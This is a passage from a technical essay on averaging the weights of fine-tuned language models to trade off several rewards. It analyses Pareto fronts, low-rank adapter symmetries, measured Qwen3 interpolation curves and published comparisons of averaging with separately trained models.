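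These rewards violate the inequality for linear mode connectivity, since 1.21 is less than 2.60, even though each model is optimal for its own penalised objective. Any S-shaped curve violates it somewhere, so a violation is not proof that averaging has damaged the network.

The covariance equals Var(r₁) − Cov(r₁, r₂), so it is negative when the two rewards mostly agree and the second varies more between responses. Shifting weight towards the second specialist then raises the first reward. Rame and colleagues saw a similar effect with two models of image aesthetics, where giving 10% or 20% of the weight to the second specialist raised the score that the first was trained on. They used a different training method, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, and the gain may instead have come from averaging out some noise in the specialists.

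### Hidden symmetries in low-rank adapters

Developers often train specialists with low-rank adaptation, where the trained addition to each frozen matrix W₀ is a product of two thin matrices, BA. Only the product affects the model, and many pairs of factors have the same product. For example, if both factors are single numbers, the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both multiply to 1, so the two adapted models are identical. Averaging the factors gives (0, 0), which multiplies to 0 and leaves W₀ without the trained addition.

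For any two adapters, averaging the factors produces

λB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)B₂A₂ − λ(1 − λ)(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

The first two terms are the average the developer wanted. The third is an error term that has the same factor λ(1 − λ) as the curvature term and equals −1 in the example.

This error is large when the two specialists' adapters start from different random values. Training usually begins with B at zero and A at random values. If the specialists draw different values for A, then averaging at λ = 0.5 keeps only a quarter of each specialist's learned change instead of half, and cross terms such as B₁A₂ add something close to noise. The specialists therefore have to share the adapter's initial values as well as the pre-trained model.

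Averaging the products avoids the error. To do this, the developer can add each adapter to W₀ and average the full matrices, or place the factors side by side in one adapter of twice the rank. The logits may still depend non-linearly on the averaged matrix.

### Measured curves

The most detailed curves come from the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3. These models are not specialists for two rewards, and they differ in format as well as behaviour, which may make the changes sharper than they would be between a helpful and a harmless model. The table gives Wu and colleagues' results for the 4-billion-parameter pair, where λ is the weight on Thinking. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The second column counts responses that contain the marker the Thinking model uses to close its reasoning.

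| λ | AIME, responses with marker | AIME, accuracy | AIME, tokens per response | IFEval, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.6% | 15,097 | 83.5% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 52.2% | 16,794 | 79.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 55.8% | 12,448 | 70.2% |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 11,189 | 68.8% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 71.0% | 12,681 | 85.9% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80.5% | 17,574 | 86.9% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 80.4% | 22,813 | 86.6% |

None of these columns is close to linear. The marker goes from almost absent to universal between 0.4 and 0.6. Wu and colleagues describe the control as smooth and precise, which fits AIME accuracy better than it fits the marker. Response length falls below its values at both endpoints before it rises. IFEval accuracy drops about 15 points below the worse endpoint, then recovers within one step of 0.1.

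Wu and colleagues attribute the drop on IFEval to questions that limit the length of the answer, but one of their examples suggests a more specific cause. In this example, the model must reply with one of three phrases and nothing else. At λ = 0.4 it reasons at length like the Thinking version, but then writes a tool-calling marker where the closing marker should be. A program can't separate the reasoning from the answer, so the response would fail a strict check. Neither original model makes this mistake. As with response B in the geometric mean, a behaviour that is rare in both original models can become common in a merged model.

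Lan and colleagues also found that scores for creative writing fell at some values of λ, mainly because of mixed formatting. They inspected the texts and found that the writing itself had not become worse.

Where the jump occurs depends on the model. For the 30-billion-parameter pair, Wu and colleagues found the marker in none of the AIME responses at λ = 0.5 and in 48% at 0.6. For a pair based on Llama-3.1-8B, the change was spread over λ values from 0.4 to 0.8. A value of λ that worked for one model is therefore only a rough guide for another.

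The λ at which the gain appears also depends on the task. Lan and colleagues tested λ from 0.6 to 0.7 in steps of 0.01, repeating each test 20 times. With the 30-billion pair, most of the gain on the 2024 AIME came between 0.60 and 0.63. On the harder 2025 AIME, most of it came between 0.61 and 0.65, and on HMMT, the hardest of the three, the gain began only around 0.69. They suggest that averaging produces models similar to the checkpoints from a training run that turns the direct model into the reasoning one, but they acknowledge that this idea has no rigorous basis.

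A simpler explanation may be enough. If a solution needs many correct steps in a row, its success rate stays low until each step is very reliable, then rises steeply. Increasing the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate from 60% to 90% on a 10-step problem, and from 0.6% to 37% on a 100-step problem.

Other measures change less abruptly. *MI-Distillation* (2026) compared the reasoning texts of averaged models using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for similar texts. The texts shifted progressively with λ. An embedding reflects a text's general content, so it can change gradually even when a short marker appears all at once. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) averaged a model trained on multiple-choice questions with one trained on open questions. The reasoning strategies of the same averaged models changed moderately on one benchmark and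 dramatically on another.

Averaging specialists that differ only in their reward can also give smooth curves. In one captioning experiment by Rame and colleagues, both training rewards changed steadily with λ, one in a nearly straight line and the other along a parabola. Averaging therefore does not always produce the sharp jumps seen in Qwen3.

### Choosing λ by measurement

If the user's reward weights w are known, λ = w is a sensible first guess, and Rame and colleagues found it close to the best choice in captioning. It can be wrong for two known reasons. First, if the specialists trained with different KL penalties, the geometric mean weights their rewards by λ/β₁ and (1 − λ)/β₂, so with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 2, λ = 0.5 acts like w = 2/3. Second, if the rewards fall off at different rates around their peaks, the one that falls faster should get more weight. For the simplest such case, Rame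 and colleagues prove that each coefficient should be proportional to the reward weight times that rate. With equal reward weights and a rate three times as high for helpfulness, the best λ is 0.75.

Testing takes little compute, so a developer needn't guess. They can reasonably start with eleven values of λ from 0 to 1, using the same validation prompts for each and the sampling settings planned for deployment. (Wu and colleagues found that changing the sampling settings at λ = 0.4 moved IFEval accuracy by only 1.6 points.) The plots should include response length and formatting errors as well as the rewards, since the rewards alone might not reveal a fault like the wrong marker.

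The developer can then add values of λ wherever neighbouring models differ a lot, which for the pair in the table means between 0.4 and 0.6 and not between 0.8 and 1. To meet a target on one measure, such as a harmlessness score of at least 2.60, the developer finds two neighbouring values of λ whose scores fall on either side of the target and keeps halving the interval between them. This works only where the curve rises or falls steadily, so the coarse sweep has to come first.

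Models inside a jump may be unreliable even if their averages look right. At λ = 0.5, about 60% of the AIME responses contained the marker and 40% did not, so the average combines two kinds of response and may not represent a typical one. A value of λ just past the jump can be a better choice. In *OckBench* (2025), which measures both accuracy and token use, the averaged 4-billion-parameter model at λ = 0.6 generated 12,092 tokens per response, compared with 27,238 for the Thinking version.

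With more specialists, an even grid soon becomes too large. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 averages of two specialists, 66 of three and 286 of four. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) instead uses the results so far to decide which coefficients to test next. Whatever the search method, the developer should measure the chosen model again on prompts that the search did not use.

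## Whether averaged weights can reach a non-convex region

Weight averaging can reach points that no weighted sum selects. It can also miss points that are easy to find with weighted sums, because the path of averaged models depends on how the network stores its behaviour as well as on the shape of the front.

### An example where averaging reaches the whole front

Take a model with a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, and let

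r₁ = θ² and r₂ = (1 − θ)²

Raising θ always raises r₁ and lowers r₂, so every θ is Pareto optimal. The front is the inward-bending curve from earlier, scaled down so that its ends are (1, 0) and (0, 1). As before, a weighted sum selects only the ends, here θ = 1 and θ = 0.

Those two ends are the specialists, and averaging them with coefficient λ gives θ = λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the averaged model passes through every point on the front, including all the unsupported ones. For example, λ = 0.7 gives the trade-off (0.49, 0.09).

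The points in between are worse than choosing at random between the two specialists, though. Picking the first specialist with probability λ scores (λ, 1 − λ) on average, which beats the averaged model's (λ², (1 − λ)²) at every λ between 0 and 1. At the midpoint, for example, the random choice averages (0.5, 0.5) and the averaged model scores (0.25, 0.25). The averaged models are worth having only if the developer can't use a randomised mixture, for instance because each response has to be acceptable on its own.

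### More parameters, same result

*On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (Toure, Auger and colleagues, 2018) proves two results that extend the one-parameter example to any number of parameters. The paper covers minimisation, but the results carry over to maximisation.

- If each reward falls off quadratically around its own best model, and the two matrices of second derivatives are proportional, then the Pareto-optimal models are exactly those on the straight line between the two best models.
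- Applying a strictly increasing function to either reward does not change which models are Pareto optimal.

Together, these mean the averaged models can cover a front of almost any shape. Suppose the specialists are a distance of 1 apart in parameter space, and each reward depends only on the distance d from its own specialist. For each of the three rewards in the table, the specialists score (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and the averaged models are the Pareto-optimal ones.

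| Reward | Scores of the midpoint | Front | What weighted sums select |
|---|---|---|---|
| −d² | (−0.25, −0.25) | Convex | Every point |
| −d | (−0.5, −0.5) | Straight | The ends, or any point at equal weights |
| −√d | (−0.71, −0.71) | Non-convex | Only the ends |

*BONO-Bench* (2026), a suite of test problems for optimisation algorithms, uses transformed quadratics to produce convex, linear and concave fronts in this way.

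So changing the scale of a reward can make part of the front unreachable by a weighted sum without affecting the line of averaged models. This holds only if the change applies to a model's overall score. Transforming each response's score before averaging the scores gives a different objective, which may have different Pareto-optimal models.

### The same front with a curved path

A small change to the θ² example makes averaging fail. Add a second parameter φ whose best setting depends on θ, and subtract a penalty from both rewards when φ is wrong:

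r₁ = θ² − (φ − θ(1 − θ))²

r₂ = (1 − θ)² − (φ − θ(1 − θ))²

The front is the same as before, because any θ can avoid the penalty with φ = θ(1 − θ). The specialists, at θ = 0 and θ = 1, both avoid it with φ = 0. Their averages also have φ = 0, so every averaged model between the ends incurs the penalty and is dominated. The midpoint, for example, scores (0.1875, 0.1875) instead of (0.25, 0.25).

Weighted sums still select only the ends of the front, so now neither method reaches the rest of it. A plot of the averaged models would look much like the one for the original example, with a smooth curve sagging below the line between the specialists. The developer couldn't tell from the plot whether the averaged models were unsupported or dominated. Training one of them further on both rewards could show which. In this example, raising φ to 0.25 improves both of the midpoint's scores, so it is dominated.

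### The two hypotheses behind rewarded soups

Rame and colleagues base rewarded soups on two working hypotheses about specialists that share a pre-trained starting point. The first, linear mode connectivity, is that every averaged model scores at least the weighted average of the specialists' scores on each reward. The second, the Pareto hypothesis, is that the averaged models form a Pareto coverage set, meaning that they include one model for every pair of scores on the front. If this second hypothesis holds, then for any weighted sum of the rewards, some averaging weight λ gives a model that maximises that sum.

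The θ² example satisfies the Pareto hypothesis but violates the connectivity hypothesis, because its midpoint scores 0.25 on each reward, below the specialists' average of 0.5. Averaging was useful in that example because the rewards along the path fell below a linear interpolation of the specialists' rewards, and the connectivity hypothesis rules this out.

Assuming connectivity also rules out a dent in the front as deep as the one around B. If the specialists score A = (10, 0) and C = (0, 10), the averaged model at λ = 0.5 must score at least (5, 5), which dominates B. More generally, for every point on the line from A to C, some averaged model matches or beats it, so no Pareto-optimal point can lie below that line.

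The path can still have smaller dents above the line between the specialists. Suppose the averaged models score (8, 5) at λ = 0.7, (6, 6) at λ = 0.5 and (5, 8) at λ = 0.3. All three satisfy the inequality, but (6, 6) lies below the line between the other two, whose midpoint is (6.5, 6.5), so no weighted sum selects it. If the path is also the front, averaging reaches an unsupported point. To exclude such dents, the inequality would have to hold between every pair of averaged models, not just relative to the specialists.

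### Assuming that the path is the front

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) rely on similar assumptions in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, a paper on generating traffic scenarios for testing self-driving cars. They average the weights of a model that favours aggressive driving and one that favours realistic driving, and say that users can navigate the entire Pareto front by changing λ. Their theoretical justification is linear mode connectivity, which only sets a minimum for the averaged models' scores.

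Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2022), in *Pareto Manifold Learning*, conjecture that the Pareto front has a linear parameterisation in parameter space, meaning that the weighted averages of some set of networks trace it. This is easier to satisfy than the Pareto hypothesis, because the networks being averaged don't have to be independently trained specialists. Their method trains these networks together. At each step it draws a random λ, averages the networks with those weights, and updates them to reduce the losses weighted by the same λ.

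Joint training can correct a mismatch like the one in φ, but its objective is still a weighted sum. In the original θ² example, with λ drawn evenly from 0 to 1, endpoints at θ = 1 and θ = 0 give an average weighted total of 0.5. Placing both endpoints at θ = 1 also gives 0.5, although every averaged model is then the same specialist. The objective therefore scores the pair that covers the front no better than the pair that doesn't.

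### A convex front that averaging misses

Connectivity does not imply the Pareto hypothesis either. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). The table compares them with two of their averages and two Pareto-optimal models.

| Model | (x, y) | r₁ | r₂ | Total at equal weights |
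|---|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Second specialist | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| Average at λ = 0.5 | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Best average for equal weights, λ = 2/7 | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Best model for equal weights | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.6 |
| Pareto-optimal model with r₁ = −2 | (1.61, −0.28) | −2 | −4.03 | −3.01 |

The specialists average −4 on r₁ and −10 on r₂, and the model at λ = 0.5 scores well above both averages. Connectivity holds at every λ because both rewards curve downwards in every direction. Yet the model in the last row scores the same as the λ = 0.5 model on r₁ and almost a point higher on r₂. Apart from the specialists, none of the averages is Pareto optimal.

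This front is convex, as Toure and colleagues prove for any two rewards of this quadratic kind, so weighted sums reach all of it. At equal weights, the best x is halfway between the specialists, but the best y is four fifths of the way to the second, because the second reward is four times as sensitive to y as the first. Weight averaging uses the same λ for both parameters, so its path through parameter space misses this point.

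Toure and colleagues give a formula for the Pareto-optimal models. If Q₁ and Q₂ describe how steeply the two rewards fall off in each direction, the best model for weights w and 1 − w is

[wQ₁ + (1 − w)Q₂]⁻¹ [wQ₁θ₁ + (1 − w)Q₂θ₂]

This formula averages the specialists with matrices in place of the single coefficient. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) gives the same kind of formula for any number of quadratic objectives.

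The formula simplifies to ordinary averages when Q₁ and Q₂ are proportional, but a weaker condition is enough. According to *Challenges of Convex Quadratic Bi-objective Benchmark Problems* (2018), the difference between the specialists only has to be a generalised eigenvector of the two matrices, which means that multiplying it by Q₁ and by Q₂ gives vectors along the same line. If the specialists above differed only in x, averaging would be exact even though the curvatures differ in y.

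### The guarantee for quadratic rewards

Rame and colleagues prove a limit on how much averaging can lose in such cases. They assume that:

- both rewards are quadratic, with a single peak
- each specialist is exactly at the peak of its own reward
- the matrices of second derivatives are diagonal, so that the effects of different parameters simply add up (it is enough that one change of coordinates makes both matrices diagonal)

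For each parameter, divide the larger of the two rewards' curvatures by the smaller, and let M be the largest of these ratios. Let Δ₁ be how much the first reward drops from the first specialist to the second, and Δ₂ how much the second reward drops in the other direction. For weights w and 1 − w, the best average falls short of the best possible weighted total by at most

w²(1 − w)² (MΔ₁ − Δ₂)(MΔ₂ − Δ₁) / ( [w(1 − w)(M − 1)² + M] · [wΔ₁ + (1 − w)Δ₂] )

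In the *Bone Soups* example, M = 4, Δ₁ = 8 and Δ₂ = 20. At equal weights, the bound is 0.62, while the actual shortfall is 0.26 for the best average and 0.9 for the average at λ = 0.5. The guarantee covers only the best λ, so a developer who sets λ equal to the reward weights w without testing other values can do worse than the bound.

The bound is also informative only when M is small. With equal reward weights and Δ₁ = Δ₂, the bound is about 3% of Δ₁ for M = 2 and 17% for M = 10, and it approaches 25% as M grows. An average at λ = 0.5 is already within that distance of a model with the top score on both rewards, which no model can beat, so the guarantee adds almost nothing when M is large. Because M is a maximum over all parameters, a single parameter out of billions could make it large. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that more diverse rewards would probably have a larger M and a looser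 guarantee.

The argument for the quadratic assumption is that fine-tuned weights stay close together, so a second-order approximation may be accurate enough. However, single-peaked quadratic rewards always have a convex front. A developer therefore can't use the guarantee to predict whether averaging will reach a non-convex region, since none exists under its assumptions.

### A theorem about KL-penalised policies

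Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that a consequence of the Pareto hypothesis is false for policies with a KL penalty. Even if each specialist is optimal for its own penalised reward, averaging the specialists' weights does not always produce the optimal policy for a weighted sum of the rewards. Their counterexample has three responses and three rewards.

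1. Reward i gives 1 to response i and 0 to the others. The reference model is uniform and β = 1, so the best policy for reward i has a logit of 1 for response i and 0 for the others.
2. The network has two layers. The first outputs three numbers, and the second turns them into logits. Specialist i uses only the ith number, with a parameter of 1 in the first layer and a parameter of 1 in the second.
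3. Averaging with coefficients λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ scales both parameters by λᵢ. The logits multiply the two, so they are λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃².
4. For reward weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal logits are t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3. Any constant t gives the same probabilities.
5. The averaged model would therefore need coefficients of √t, √(t + 1/3) and √(t + 2/3). Even with t = 0 they add up to about 1.39, but the coefficients have to add up to 1.

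No average of the weights produces the optimal policy, even though the network can represent it. As in *Bone Soups*, the front is convex, and optimizing a weighted sum of the objectives would produce that policy.

The theorem proves that the loss exists but doesn't establish how small or large the loss can be. In this example, the optimal policy has a penalised total of 0.370. An average with coefficients of 0, 0.3 and 0.7 gets 0.366, which is most of the possible improvement over the untrained reference's 0.333. A different network could lose much more.

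### When the logits are directly adjustable

Averaging is exactly optimal in the same problem if the specialists store their behaviour differently. Suppose all three use the first of the three numbers in the first layer and differ only in how the second layer turns it into logits. Specialist i still has a logit of 1 for response i and 0 for the others, so its behaviour is unchanged. But the averaged logits are now λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ instead of their squares. Setting the coefficients to 0, 1/3 and 2/3 gives the optimal policy.

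The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier result that averaging KL-penalised specialists gives the optimal policy for w = λ when the logits are linear in the parameters. Shi and colleagues make the same point about language models in which only a final linear layer differs. When several layers differ, their parameters multiply, so the argument no longer applies.

They also show in a real network how much the way a model's weights are stored can affect averaging. They reversed the signs of two sets of attention parameters in the last two layers of a T5-large specialist. The two reversals cancel, so the specialist behaves the same, but its averages with another specialist became noticeably worse.

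The exact result doesn't show that averaging can reach non-convex regions either. A network that can set every response's logit freely has a convex front, so averaging reaches the same policies as weighted sums and the front has no unsupported points.

Even then, the result depends on which divergence the penalty uses. It fails, for example, with forward KL, which measures the divergence from the reference to the trained model rather than the reverse. A counterexample has three responses, a uniform reference, β = 1 and two rewards, one that is 1 for the first response only and one that is 1 for the second only. At equal weights, the optimal policy returns the third response 24.2% of the time, but averaging the specialists' logits gives 23.2%. No other λ gives the optimal policy either, because that policy makes the first two responses equally likely, and the averaged logits do so only at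 λ = 0.5.

Real specialists are also not exactly optimal, and Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss when logits are combined. Suppose that each specialist's log-probability for every response is within L of the optimal value, and that the KL divergence from the reference to each specialist, actual or optimal, is at most C. The combined policy then falls short of the optimum by at most 2eᶜL, in units of β. But L applies to complete responses, and an error of 0.01 per token can add up to 5 over 500 tokens, so the bound is of little practical use for long answers.

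### What the specialists reveal about compromises

Without a penalty, two specialists may contain no information about which compromise is best. Shi and colleagues give an example with four responses. The first scores (1, −1), the second scores (−1, 1), and one of the remaining two scores (0.5, 0.5) while the other scores (0, 0).

The specialists return only the first or second response, regardless of which of the other two is good. If training produces the same two specialists in both cases, their average is also the same, so it can't be the best policy for equal weights in both. No other method that uses only the specialists can solve this problem either. The point (0.5, 0.5) is above the line between the specialists, so optimizing a weighted sum would find it immediately.

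With a KL penalty, each specialist keeps some probability on every response that the reference can return, and it returns the response at (0.5, 0.5) more often than the one at (0, 0). Combining the specialists' probabilities can then identify the better compromise.

The running example has the same problem. With no penalty, the specialists always return A and C, and their behaviour doesn't show whether B exists or whether some λ would produce it.

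## Averaged language models compared with separately trained ones

The theorems do not establish how much averaging loses in practice. Since 2023, several groups have tested this by comparing averages of two specialist models with models trained on weighted sums of the same rewards, but their results conflict.

### What a fair comparison needs

Every run should start from the same model and get the same amount of training. Averaging will still need less training in total, because it takes only one run per reward. Using less training is a good reason to average, but it isn't evidence that an averaged model is as good as the separately trained model it replaces.

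The comparison also needs several seeds. All the averaged models come from the same two specialists, so one poor training run can make the whole set worse. For the same reason, eleven points on a smooth curve are not eleven independent results. To get error bars, a developer has to train several pairs of specialists and average each pair.

Averaged models may be closer to the reference model than separately trained ones. If two specialists have moved equally far from it in perpendicular directions, their midpoint has moved only 71% as far. The midpoint's rewards could then be lower because it has changed less, as if it had been trained with a stronger KL penalty. The averaged and separately trained models should therefore have similar KL divergences from the reference model, or the results should at least include the divergences.

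Both sets need the same number of points, because hypervolume rises with the number of models even when all of them are on the same front. On the quarter circle from earlier, with a reference point of (0, 0), three models evenly spaced by angle dominate an area of 50, five dominate 66.6 and eleven dominate 74.3. Eleven models that scored 5% lower on both rewards would dominate 67.0, slightly more than five models on the front. Averaged models can easily outnumber separately trained ones, because each extra value of λ takes almost no compute, while each extra weight w requires a training run. *One Model for All* (2026), for instance, limits its separately trained baseline to five weight settings.

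The value of λ is best chosen on held-out prompts. If eleven averaged models were equally good and each measured score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.13, the highest score would be about 0.2 too high on average.

Researchers also have to specify which hypervolume they report. Rame and colleagues measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better, while most later papers use the area that the models dominate, so higher is better. The relative size of a difference in dominated area also depends on the reference point. Raising both scores from 8 to 8.4 increases this area by 10% with a reference point of (0, 0) and by 96% with (7, 7).

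Even a comparison that meets all these conditions can't show that averaging reached a non-convex region. The usual baseline is a set of models trained on weighted sums, which select only supported points. If the averaged models match this baseline, they cover the supported part of the front about as well as it does, but the rest of the front remains untested. Testing the rest would require a baseline that can reach unsupported points, such as models trained with Chebyshev scalarization.

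### Rewarded soups in 2023

Rame and colleagues compared weight averaging with separate training on language, images and robot control. For language, they trained the 2023 model LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning with low-rank adapters, changing only the reward between runs.

Rame and colleagues trained weighted-sum models across the range of weights for two summarisation datasets, with one reward for completeness and one for faithfulness to the source. On news stories, the averaged models left an area of 0.367 uncovered, compared with 0.340 for the separately trained ones, so averaging missed 8% more. On Reddit posts the figures were 1.176 and 1.186, a difference of less than 1% in favour of averaging, which is best read as a tie. Rame and colleagues give no error bars and describe the fronts as having the same shape.

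The comparison on three other language tasks (answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant) used only one model per task trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards, with equal weights. In each task, the front produced by weight averaging passed through that model's scores. These were easy tests because the two reward models in each task both judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in their architecture and training, so the two objectives conflicted little.

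The results outside language were mixed:

- In image captioning, the rewards were two measures of word overlap with human captions, BLEU1 and ROUGE. Both methods left an uncovered area of 0.140.
- In image generation, with a diffusion model of 2.2 billion parameters and two reward models for aesthetic quality, the averaged front was better than the weighted-sum one.
- In locomotion, a simulated humanoid had one reward for speed alone and another that also charged for effort. The model trained with equal weights ended slightly above the averaged front.
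- In visual grounding, where the model finds an object from a description, the rewards were accuracy on small, medium and large objects. Training on all three together left the model about where it had started, and so did averaging the three specialists equally.

The last result is a reminder that two methods can tie because neither improved anything.

Rame and colleagues also calculated how well each method serves users whose preferences are spread evenly over all weights. For each user, they picked the best of eleven averages or the best of M separately trained models, with the M weights drawn at random. Separate training needed many more than two runs to do as well as averaging. This is a fair measure of what two runs can achieve, but it mostly reflects how well each method's models cover the range of preferences. If the two random weights were 0.4 and 0.5, a user who cared only about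 one reward would get a poor match however good both models were.

### Averaging parameters and combining predictions

In 2024, Shi and colleagues added a third method to the comparison, multi-objective decoding (MOD). It keeps the specialists separate and combines their predictions for each token, using the geometric mean described earlier. MOD needs more compute to run than an averaged model because every specialist must process the text.

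Shi and colleagues' main test used LLaMA-2-7B with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They report that MOD clearly beat weight averaging for every pair of rewards. With equal weights on all three, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of weight averaging.

That percentage is hard to interpret. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so adding a constant to every score would change the percentage without changing either model. Shi and colleagues also set λ equal to the reward weights w, and a search over λ might have found a better average. They could not measure MOD's KL divergence directly and printed sample responses instead, so some of MOD's lead may come from moving further from the reference model.

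Their results also rank averaging against separate training, in two cases:

- For harmlessness and humour, the separately trained models beat MOD, which beat the averages.
- For Alpaca-7B, with one set of preference pairs for better answers and another for safer ones, the separately trained models were slightly ahead of MOD, which was generally ahead of the averages. The baseline here was MODPO, a version of DPO for weighted sums, and its scores were means over three seeds.

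On Reddit summaries, MOD's front was generally outside both of the others, which leaves averaging and separate training unranked.

MOD's lead did not recur when Xie and colleagues compared it with plain averaging on LLaMA-2-7B in 2025, again with eleven models for each method. MOD's hypervolume (higher is better) was 1.08 against 1.06 for averaging on helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.09 against 1.12 on helpfulness and humour, and 0.62 against 0.61 on summaries. The gap between averaging parameters and averaging predictions apparently depends on how the specialists were trained.

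### A baseline with too few points

Xie and colleagues also tested averaging against weighted-sum training on T5-large, an older and much smaller language model, in a task that required long answers to questions. At first sight the averages won all three comparisons:

| Objectives | Hypervolume, averages | Hypervolume, weighted sums | Points on each front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality and relevance | 0.28 | 0.27 | 11 and 2 |
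| Completeness and relevance | 0.82 | 0.61 | 11 and 3 |
| Factuality and completeness | 0.17 | 0.16 | 10 and 2 |

The number of points could account for all of this. In the middle row, the weighted-sum models have 74% of the averages' hypervolume. On the quarter circle, going from eleven models to three left 67% of the hypervolume, even though every model was on the true front. In the other two rows, the hypervolumes are closer still, although the weighted-sum fronts have only two points. Judging by the table, the individual weighted-sum models seem, if anything, better than the averages.

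When Xie and colleagues trained for all three objectives at once, the front of the separately trained models dominated that of the averaged models. This is a stronger result than a difference in hypervolume, because adding more averages of the same quality would not reverse it.

### Merging models or mixing their training data

Some developers teach a model several skills by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, without rewards. Training one model on a mixture of the datasets is then equivalent to using a weighted sum, and training one model per dataset and averaging their weights is equivalent to making a rewarded soup. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) cites several recent studies in which merging was a highly effective substitute for joint training, provided the parameters had changed relatively little.

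Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, report cases where merging failed on two current open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-7B. They trained each specialist model on 10,000 examples. When they averaged a maths specialist and a code specialist of the Qwen model, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from about 85% to below 50% as the code specialist's share of the average increased. No average came close to matching both the maths specialist on maths and the code specialist on code.

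Averaging did not cause all of that fall, since the code specialist alone scored only 54% on MATH-500. With a third specialist for following instructions and λ chosen by grid search, the averaged Qwen model scored 83.1%, compared with 80.4% for a single model trained on a data mixture whose proportions came from merging experiments. The averaged OLMo model also scored higher on one of the coding tests, 64.6% to 62.2%. So averaging did at least as well as mixing the data on some measures, although the error bars come from repeated evaluations and do not include variation between training runs.

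A smaller experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B and gave all three skills equal weight. The average of the specialists and the model trained on mixed data had similar overall scores but different strengths:

| Method | Maths | Code | Following instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three specialists | 37.0 | 27.8 | 37.7 | 34.1 |
| One model, mixed data | 32.4 | 24.1 | 43.6 | 33.4 |

This is a tie if judged only by the mean. The averaged model may also have drawn on more data. In the main experiments, each specialist was trained on 10,000 examples and a mixture contained the same number, so three specialists together used three times as many. The same would be true here if the small experiment followed that design.

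Averaging did worst when the model had to switch between two behaviours. Kim and colleagues trained one specialist to answer directly and another to reason at length first, and wanted one model that would do either on request. The averaged models behaved like whichever specialist had the larger weight, regardless of the request. An OLMo model trained on mixed examples kept its direct answers short and its reasoning long.

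Kim and colleagues think the specialists had drifted too far apart in parameter space, citing the drops in accuracy along the line between them. The averaged model's failure to switch between kinds of answer may have a simpler explanation. Each specialist saw only one kind of answer in training, so nothing taught it to choose based on the request. The model trained on mixed data saw both kinds, so it had to learn the difference. If that is right, bringing the specialists closer together would not be enough unless their training data also contained both kinds of request.

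### Reinforcement learning on models from 2025 and 2026

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) contains the most recent comparison. Their method trains the adapters together, but their baselines include plain averages and separately trained models. They used Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B and Olmo 3 7B.

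The set-up meets several conditions for a fair comparison. Every run started from the same base model, generated 32,000 responses and used a KL coefficient of 0.2. The separately trained sets had one run at each of five weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The averaged models combined the two runs at weights 0 and 1, using eleven values of λ. All methods used the same test prompts, and the hypervolume is the dominated area.

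Karouzos and Aletras trained one version of the five-model set with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. They trained a second version with GDPO, a variant of GRPO that puts each reward on a common scale within that group of responses before weighting it. Because the scale changes from group to group, GDPO doesn't maximise a fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards. The averaged specialists were all trained with GDPO.

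The clearest result is on school maths problems with extra instructions about format, length or wording, where the two objectives were answering correctly and following the instructions. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the five GDPO models had a hypervolume of 0.830, the highest of any baseline and therefore higher than that of the averaged models. The averages had eleven points against GDPO's five, and both sets had the same two models at the ends, so the averages' lower score must come from the models in between.

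On the 9-billion-parameter model, the best baseline on the same task was the set of five models trained with GRPO, which scored 0.695. The difference in algorithm could explain some of the gap, since the averaged models were made from specialists trained with GDPO. On Olmo, the best baseline was a method that routes between adapters, so that result doesn't show how averaging compares with separate training.

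Another task was to rewrite comments so that they kept their wording but revealed less about the writer. With the 27-billion-parameter model, the GRPO models were again the best baseline, with a hypervolume of 0.441. GDPO's scaling lowered the results of Karouzos and Aletras's own method on this task, so it may have lowered those of the averages too. The test set had only 111 comments, so a rate near 45% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With the 9-billion-parameter model, Karouzos and Aletras describe averaging as competitive at some trade-offs.

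Helpfulness and harmlessness, the trade-off most developers care about, gave the least informative comparison. On the 9-billion-parameter model, no baseline scored above 5.44 for helpfulness, even when trained on helpfulness alone. Karouzos and Aletras's method scored 5.59 with equal weights on both rewards, and was more harmless than all ten separately trained models. A model trained only for helpfulness should be at least as helpful as one that balances both rewards, so the helpfulness-only runs had probably stopped well short of what they could achieve, and averages that matched them would have matched a weak baseline.

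### Models that take the preference as an input

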